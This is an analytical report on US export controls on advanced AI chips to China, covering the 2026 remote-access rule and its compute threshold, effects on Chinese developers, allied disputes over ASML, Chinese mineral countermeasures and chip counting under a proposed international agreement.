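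Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms (reported by Kok and colleagues). Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that this overseas compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

The two estimates are roughly compatible. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei was due to make another 880,000 in 2026. If all of these were in mainland China, another million abroad would be 26 per cent of the total. Other suppliers' chips would lower that share somewhat.

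The projected growth matters more than the existing stock. An extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents in one year is about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If the rule prevented this growth, Huawei would have to triple its production to replace it while its stock of foreign memory is running out.

### The remote-access licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It restricts advanced chips according to their intended use (an "end-use control") rather than classifying the rental of computing power as an export. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following a presidential order.

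Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced accelerator needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. It also applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

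The licence requirement can also apply after export. If a data centre buys accelerators for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if they took no part in the original export. Chips built into a foreign server also remain under US authority. US rules normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

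BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products to show in an online shop or which videos to show on a social network. A company like ByteDance could therefore keep renting many accelerators for its apps. The exemption will be hard to police, because a company can switch the same accelerators from recommending videos to training a language model.

### What 12 million TPP allows

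Computing power is "significant" when the accelerators serving Chinese companies exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. For the H200:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives similar figures of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s (an earlier Blackwell chip). The table extends the calculation to newer chips. Rubin's TPP is based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 4-bit speed.

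| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 |

The threshold is stricter for newer chips because TPP includes their fast 4-bit arithmetic. A data centre at the limit could offer Chinese customers 760 H100-equivalents if it used H200s, but only 500 if it used B300s. If it used Rubins, it would have little more than one rack of 72 chips.

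At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H200s would take 52 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's and about 25 months to complete one the size of GPT-4's. Training a smaller model that uses 40 billion weights per token on 15 trillion tokens would take about four and a half months, and the distillation in the earlier example would take just over two hours. The rule therefore blocks frontier training at any one site but leaves developers enough compute to fine-tune models, distil stronger ones and serve a modest number of users.

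BIS adds up the accelerators in linked data centres to prevent operators from avoiding the threshold by renting out 700 chips in each of many places. Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. For example, an operator that rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites provides a total of 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the sites were separate, each would provide 7.9 million TPP and need no licence.

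The definition restricts training more than inference, because inference can run at unconnected sites. But Chinese companies would need about 1,300 separate sites to run 1 million H100-equivalents abroad while keeping each site under the threshold, even if they used H200s. That is impractical, so most of their large overseas contracts will need licences.

### Data centres with existing Chinese customers

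Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". (A separate grace period of 30 days covers some chips that were already on their way.)

The 90-day provision is a weaker legal tool than the rest of the rule. The chips arrived when renting them to Chinese customers was legal, so BIS has no new export to block. It can instead threaten to block the owner's next purchase. That threat gives an owner that expects to buy Rubin chips in 2027 good reason to give up its Chinese customers, but it has less effect on an owner that plans to use its existing chips until they wear out. Owners may also challenge some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, which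 Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

Owners must have the licence by the deadline, and applying by then is not enough. If BIS still takes months to decide some applications, data centres may have to drop Chinese customers whose contracts BIS would eventually have approved.

### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

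Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company would need one to do the same. The exemption does not cover remote access, so Microsoft would still need a licence to use the chips for Chinese customers above the threshold.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia. It also makes supervision easier for BIS, which has more power over a company based in the United States than over a local operator. The five countries' governments also have a reason to help, because BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls for any country that tolerates evasion. Singapore's prime minister has said the country can facilitate US checks and will not allow circumvention, according to The Straits Times.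 Malaysia plans to alert its data centres about companies on US blacklists.

### First effects on Chinese developers

By early December, the remote-access rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. Most of the reported effects are therefore expected rather than observed.

The Chinese developer Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites a source who said the release was delayed partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule is very unlikely to have caused that delay, because it arrived in the second half of November. However, Reuters' sources said the rule could push the release from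 the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would not arrive until mid-2027 in that case. This is the worst case, and BIS may still license some of Moonshot's contracts.

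Both accounts come from unnamed people who know the companies, and a developer may prefer to blame a late model on outside causes. But the claim about Moonshot is plausible, because KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, the design would reduce Z.AI's need for compute.

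Tencent said that reduced access to advanced compute could lengthen the development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre target. These on-the-record statements are better evidence than anonymous remarks because executives have to be careful about what they tell shareholders. Neither company said how long a delay or how large a cut it expected.

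Kok and colleagues report that bankers have already paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. The loan would have bought about 12,000 B300s at an assumed price of $40,000 each, 60 times the number the threshold allows. Benjamin Ho of Maybank says at least two of Nvidia's server partners have also suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

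The Business Times reports that Asian data-centre owners are now looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly cost of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Other things could explain a change this small, but it is what one would expect if Chinese demand fell while the number of chips stayed the same. The rule does not reduce the world's supply of accelerators, so developers elsewhere can rent those that Chinese companies give up.

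### Nvidia's limits on its own customers

Nvidia had started to restrict its cloud customers before the rule came out. In early November, it reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 per cent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

That limit is much looser than the government's. If revenue is proportional to the number of chips, a provider with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's policy, but only about 200 without a licence under the November rule. Still, the policy shows how a concentrated market helps enforcement. Nvidia supplies most of the world's data centres with accelerators, and few owners can risk being refused the next generation of chips, so it can demand information and commitments that BIS would struggle to obtain itself.

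Nvidia's willingness to do this depends partly on political pressure. Jensen Huang, who had argued for continued sales to China, returned as chief executive on 23 November, eleven days after resigning. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the company to "double down on compliance" to avoid looking too close to China.

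### Enforcement and bills in Congress

BIS administers these controls, along with export controls for every other industry, on a small budget. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that the president had requested $303 million for the agency, a 60 per cent increase. That implies an existing budget of about $190 million, less than the price of 5,000 B300s at $40,000 each.

The November rule adds to BIS's work because customs officers can inspect a crate of chips but cannot see who is using a data centre over a network. BIS therefore requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership by Chinese companies. The licence requirement applies only when someone has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under US export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by deliberately not asking.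 But if a customer hides its true owner, the data centre may have no such knowledge.

BIS must also enforce a rule it did not write, which is unusual. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen this before. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued the 132-page text without first asking for comments. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may still change the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, which Morrison Foerster names as the main points to raise.

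One bill in Congress would give BIS more information without many more inspectors. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would reward people who report export violations with money from the resulting penalties and protect them through measures such as anonymous reporting. AI Frontiers was still urging Congress to pass it in February 2026. The bill predates the remote-access rule but could help enforce it, because a data centre's engineers and accountants are often the only people besides the customer who can see which company is using its accelerators. BIS would still need enough staff to investigate their reports and decide on the licence applications now arriving from data centres around the world.

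## Whether export controls keep or lose their leverage

The United States has leverage over Chinese AI developers because it can withhold accelerators and parts that they cannot yet replace. Supporters of export controls think this leverage will last long enough to keep China behind in AI. Critics think the controls are making it end sooner by giving Chinese companies a reason to build replacements.

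### The argument that controls preserve a lead

The supporters' argument has five premises:

1. Training and serving frontier models takes large numbers of advanced accelerators.
2. Those accelerators need parts and machines from a few firms, and the United States and its allies can tell these firms where to sell.
3. China cannot make adequate replacements in the years that matter.
4. The allied governments will go on withholding the parts and machines.
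5. The delay to China is worth more than the controls cost.

AI Frontiers applies this argument to memory. In February 2026 it reported that three companies accounted for 97 per cent of HBM wafer production and that the generation CXMT was developing was three to four years behind theirs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agreement that builds on the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Belfield considers the controls "mostly successful" at limiting the spread of the best chips, despite some re-exports through third countries.

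CXMT has since started making small amounts of HBM3E, so the third premise now depends more on volume than on technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still grow by two-thirds over those two years if Nvidia's doubled each year.

China trails the United States by much more in chips than in AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chinese developers have stayed this close partly by renting Nvidia chips abroad and distilling American models, so their record does not show how they would do without either. The new remote-access rule will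 test how much they depend on rented chips.

History gives little reason to expect a permanent lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of Cold War studies that found no "substantial evidence" that export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that a performance gap created by controls would last long. But the argument requires only a delay of some years, and the fifth premise then depends on what happens in those years. A two-year delay matters much more to someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 than to someone who expects decades of gradual competition.

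### The argument that controls defeat themselves

The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, who made the case while he was running Nvidia. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before the controls, Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia, so domestic designers had few customers.
2. The controls took Nvidia's best chips off the market and guaranteed domestic designers customers.
3. Those customers bring revenue and experience, so domestic chips improve faster than they otherwise would.
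4. Once they are good and plentiful enough, withholding foreign chips no longer has any effect.

Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). A year later, he said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei (eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026)).

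*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a January 2025 Brookings article arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes compute-efficient models and software optimisation as Chinese responses to the controls. These efficiency gains are weaker evidence that the controls are self-defeating, because American developers can copy the methods that Chinese companies publish and use them on far more hardware.

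The first two premises fit the market data well. The third is true of software, since DeepSeek now writes and publishes tools for Ascend chips, but it fits manufacturing less well. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and buyers wait over a year for its latest chips, so another guaranteed customer lengthens the queue without increasing the supply of HBM.

Controls on finished accelerators therefore send Huawei customers, while controls on parts limit how many it can serve. According to AI Frontiers, the US decision to allow H200 sales was partly an attempt to exploit this difference. Chinese companies with access to H200s would have less reason to buy Huawei's chips, while the HBM controls would keep Huawei from making enough of them.

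### Chinese policy before 2022

The self-defeat argument also assumes that China would have replaced foreign chips more slowly without the controls. But the Chinese government was trying to replace them long before the first accelerator controls in October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second, of about 204 billion, in 2019. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70 per cent domestic supply of core components and materials within ten years. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019.

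This policy had not won over accelerator buyers by 2022, when Nvidia still had 95 per cent of the Chinese market by its own account, which supports Huang's argument. But the United States had already imposed some controls by then, cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, soon after the first Ascend training chips came out. Demand for accelerators was also much smaller before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so designers had less to gain from challenging Nvidia.

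Samsung and SK Hynix could still sell ordinary DRAM in China, yet CXMT raised its share of world DRAM revenue from 4 to 10 per cent in a year. The worldwide shortage helped, and memory modules are easier to swap than accelerators, which need their own software. Even so, CXMT's growth shows that a state-backed Chinese chip maker can gain customers quickly without a foreign ban on exports of competing products.

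The accelerator controls probably made Chinese companies change suppliers several years earlier than they otherwise would have. Those controls are less likely to have sped up construction of Chinese chip plants, which the government was already paying for and which the equipment controls have slowed.

### When the two arguments cross

Both arguments can be right at different times. Controls reduce China's supply at once, and any boost to domestic production builds up over the years. Let *S* be domestic output at the start, *M* the yearly imports that controls prevent, *b* the factor by which domestic output would grow each year without controls, and *a* the factor with them. China's yearly supply under controls catches up when:

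S × aᵗ = S × bᵗ + M

Suppose *S* is 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about Huawei's output in 2026, and *M* is 1 million, the most that the reported H200 licences allow. Suppose also that domestic output would grow 30 per cent a year without controls. The growth rates here are invented.

| Domestic growth under controls | Yearly supply catches up | Total supply since the start catches up |
|---|---|---|
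| 30% a year | never | never |
| 40% a year | after 4.2 years | after about 7 years |
| 60% a year | after 2.3 years | after about 4 years |

Estimates of Chinese production do not yet show such a boost, and a lack of memory could even reduce Huawei's output in 2027. How long the controls help the United States therefore depends mostly on the restrictions on memory and equipment, for which it needs its allies' help.

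### What a denied chip costs during a shortage

In a shortage, a seller can offer the chips it may not send to China to someone else. Its loss on each one is:

loss = profit on the Chinese sale − (share resold × profit on the other sale)

If an accelerator sells for $40,000 everywhere and costs $10,000 to make, Nvidia loses nothing if it can resell every chip, an average of $15,000 per chip if it can resell half, and $30,000 per chip if it can resell none.

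Nvidia's recent results are close to the first case. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier, although it sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. The formula also explains why the sudden ban on the H20 cost Nvidia so much. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and hardly anyone else wanted it, so the ban left the company with hundreds of thousands unsold even while other accelerators were scarce.

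A shortage also makes each blocked sale to China more effective. If a chip that would have gone to China goes to an American developer instead, the gap between them changes by two chips. In a glut, the American developer could have bought a chip anyway, so the gap changes by only one.

When memory is the bottleneck, selling a million newly made H200s to China could deprive other buyers of more compute than China gains. Those H200s would contain 141 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 490,000 B300s, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that TSMC has the logic and packaging capacity to make the B300s.

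Scarcity also weakens the argument that export controls defeat themselves by helping Huawei. Even without controls, Nvidia could not fill every Chinese order now, so some buyers would turn to Huawei anyway. In a glut, Nvidia could sell China large numbers of good chips at low prices, and only the controls or Chinese import policy would protect Huawei from that competition.

Memory and chip makers may face a glut from about 2028, when plants now under construction open. Companies with unsold stock would then have a stronger reason to lobby against the controls, which by then would also be doing more to protect their Chinese competitors.

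### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang argues for selling to China partly on the grounds that controls help Huawei. He has also said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology (Fortune, 2025). If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, other countries that adopt it will need those chips too. Huang also thinks China can compete without American hardware because it has cheap energy and many talented researchers (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

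The software argument has some force, since moving a model from CUDA to CANN takes skilled labour that companies would rather avoid. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, a reply published by AI Frontiers in December 2025, argues that the idea of securing software loyalty through hardware sales comes from the competition over 5G mobile networks and rests on a misunderstanding of how AI works. DeepSeek has shown that a capable company can do the porting. Selling Nvidia chips to China would probably slow the growth of Huawei's software but not stop it.

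A more direct objection is that H200s would strengthen Chinese AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that access to them could increase China's ability to build and run large models, because Huawei can make so few accelerators. Huang has replied that China already has "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. But Chinese buyers have paid three times the earlier price for H200 servers, and Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that losing American chips will set them back.

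Looser American rules might also win back much less of the market than Huang expects, since Beijing has refused most of the licensed H200s. Nvidia would profit from any sales it made, while the military and economic risks of stronger Chinese AI would fall mostly on others. Nvidia's commercial interest does not make Huang's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims against data from other sources.

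### Allies with different interests

The fourth premise of the lead-preservation argument, that allies will keep withholding supplies, is now in dispute. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allied governments 150 days to align their equipment controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their companies. The bill covers both ASML's immersion lithography machines, an older type that SMIC uses for advanced chips, and the servicing of machines already in China.

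Unlike a ban on sales, a servicing ban would reduce the output of existing plants as their machines broke down. It would therefore harm ASML's Chinese customers more and give them more reason to retaliate.

The Dutch government has objected for months to US plans to restrict ASML's exports. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was already irritated after talks in Washington in June. In November the government called the US bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sjoerdsma then told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Dutch would consider countermeasures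 with the EU if it passed. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, People's Daily Online, 2026). The last two articles come from Chinese state media, which gain from stressing the quarrel, but Stanciuc's report supports their account of the Dutch position.

The Dutch object to the MATCH Act mainly because Washington would be deciding for them. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML as the reasons. The Netherlands still blocks sales of extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so the strongest choke point remains in place. The dispute is about how much further the controls should go, and the bill could make the Dutch less willing to cooperate on those they now support.

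Japan's interests differ because Tokyo Electron earns so much of its revenue in China. AI Frontiers suggests that the United States either persuade Japan to change its laws or help Tokyo Electron find other customers, and revoke Japan's exemption from US rules only as a last resort. Other customers should be easier to find than usual, since TSMC and the memory makers want more machines than their suppliers can deliver. But they may not want the same machines as Chinese plants, and an equipment maker that leaves China could permanently lose its customers there to Naura.

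South Korea has lost relatively little from the HBM controls during the shortage. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks that Chinese companies bought from Samsung in one month at over $1 billion. Bernstein estimates Samsung's HBM sales for the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion, and Samsung can use the wafers it no longer needs for Chinese orders to make ordinary DRAM, which sells at record prices. But Samsung and SK Hynix have memory plants in China, which the Chinese government could obstruct and which need American permission for new equipment. If memory prices collapsed, Chinese orders would become attractive again.

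In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip-control measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval they needed agreed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. US officials already refuse these sales, but a law would make the refusal more reliable. It would also make US leverage less flexible, because the president could no longer offer to restore supply quickly in return for a concession.

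### Exposure to Taiwan and South Korea

The countries that benefit from concentrated supply also bear most of the risk. Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic and for CoWoS packaging, and South Korean companies earn about 83 per cent of HBM revenue. A war or major earthquake in either place could stop most production of advanced accelerators for months or years.

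Making the logic in one country and the memory in another does not spread the risk, because an accelerator needs both. If the yearly chance of a long stoppage were 2 per cent in Taiwan and 1 per cent in South Korea (invented figures), and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

The risks may be connected, since a war over Taiwan could also disrupt Korean shipping. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that Korean memory makers depend on imported machinery and chemicals, so a stoppage elsewhere could affect them too.

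Governments in the United States, Europe and Asia are paying for new plants to reduce these risks. American leverage over China does not depend on the plants being in Taiwan. If TSMC makes the same chips in Arizona, it still decides who gets them, and the same US rules apply. Spreading production among allies therefore makes production safer without necessarily giving China a new supplier, although Washington may have to persuade each new host government.

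The controls also change who would suffer most from a war over Taiwan. American chip designers would lose nearly all their supply of leading-edge logic chips, while Huawei could still get chips from SMIC. China would still lose TSMC's phone processors and much of its foreign trade, but one of its reasons to avoid a war weakens as its AI industry depends less on Taiwan.

### Chinese countermeasures

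China has choke points too. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Exporters have needed a licence for seven of them since April 2025. China added five more in October 2025 and extended its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers foreign chips. It suspended the October measures after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and extended the suspension by two months in November 2026 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

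China has also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but sales to American military users remain banned (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

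| Chinese measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licences | seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium for strong magnets | in force |
| October 2025 controls | five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery and graphite materials | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the United States | gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials | suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
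| October 2026 proposal | 23 AI technologies | draft |

The threat over minerals appears to have worked at least once. During trade talks, China suspended its October 2025 controls, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, a chip control that would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. US manufacturers needed Chinese metals at the time, but the talks covered many subjects, so outsiders cannot tell which concessions were exchanged for which.

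This leverage has limits too. BIS published its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and eight days later China still extended the suspension of its gallium ban. China may be saving its response for the wider trade deal the two governments are negotiating, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The two-month extensions let China reconsider in January, when Congress may already have passed the new chip bills.

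Using minerals controls can erode China's leverage, just as using chip controls can erode that of the United States. Refineries are easier to copy than extreme-ultraviolet machines, so China would probably lose its leverage sooner. For now, China can do more immediate damage, because a factory without magnets stops work within weeks, while a developer without new accelerators can keep using its old ones.

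The proposed AI controls offer less leverage because they exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and because American developers have strong models of their own. Their main effect would probably be to help China keep its unpublished methods at home and to let it decide which countries get help building Chinese AI systems.

### Counting chips under a future agreement

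Some researchers want to preserve concentrated supply for a different reason. It would let governments count accelerators under an international agreement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

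At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in five years. Someone with about 290 hidden H100s could reach the upper limit in 100 days. Finding so few chips would be very hard. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore have to register accelerators at the factory and follow each one to its data centre.

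Concentrated production makes export controls practical. Belfield compares accelerators with the equipment and materials that nuclear exporters control. Each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and that governments would struggle to regain this ability once they lost it.

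Meters built into chips could check how owners use them, but Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then production may be less concentrated.

A second supply chain in China weakens the case that export controls will keep their leverage. Estimates of how much computing capacity China can make in 2026 with its own HBM range from about 120,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between those estimates is large enough for more than 1,600 hidden clusters of 290 H100-equivalent chips each. Huawei's own plants have no published output figures.

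China's advanced chip production is concentrated in a few companies, so inspectors could count its accelerators too if the government let them in. The draft agreement assumes it would. But a second supply chain removes the ability to make China comply. Under Belfield's proposal, for example, countries that reject inspections could not import advanced chips, but that threat would put little pressure on a country that makes enough of its own.

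Export controls both help and hinder a future agreement. They keep some chips out of uncounted data centres now, but they also encourage smuggling and Chinese production. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the sales records inspectors would rely on. Selling China registered accelerators would keep more of its compute countable, but the United States would lose part of its lead.

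Even a perfect count would become less useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a capability that takes 16 H100s five years of training to reach today would take them about 200 days in two years' time. To keep the count useful for longer, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, but governments would find that research much harder to monitor than a few chip factories.
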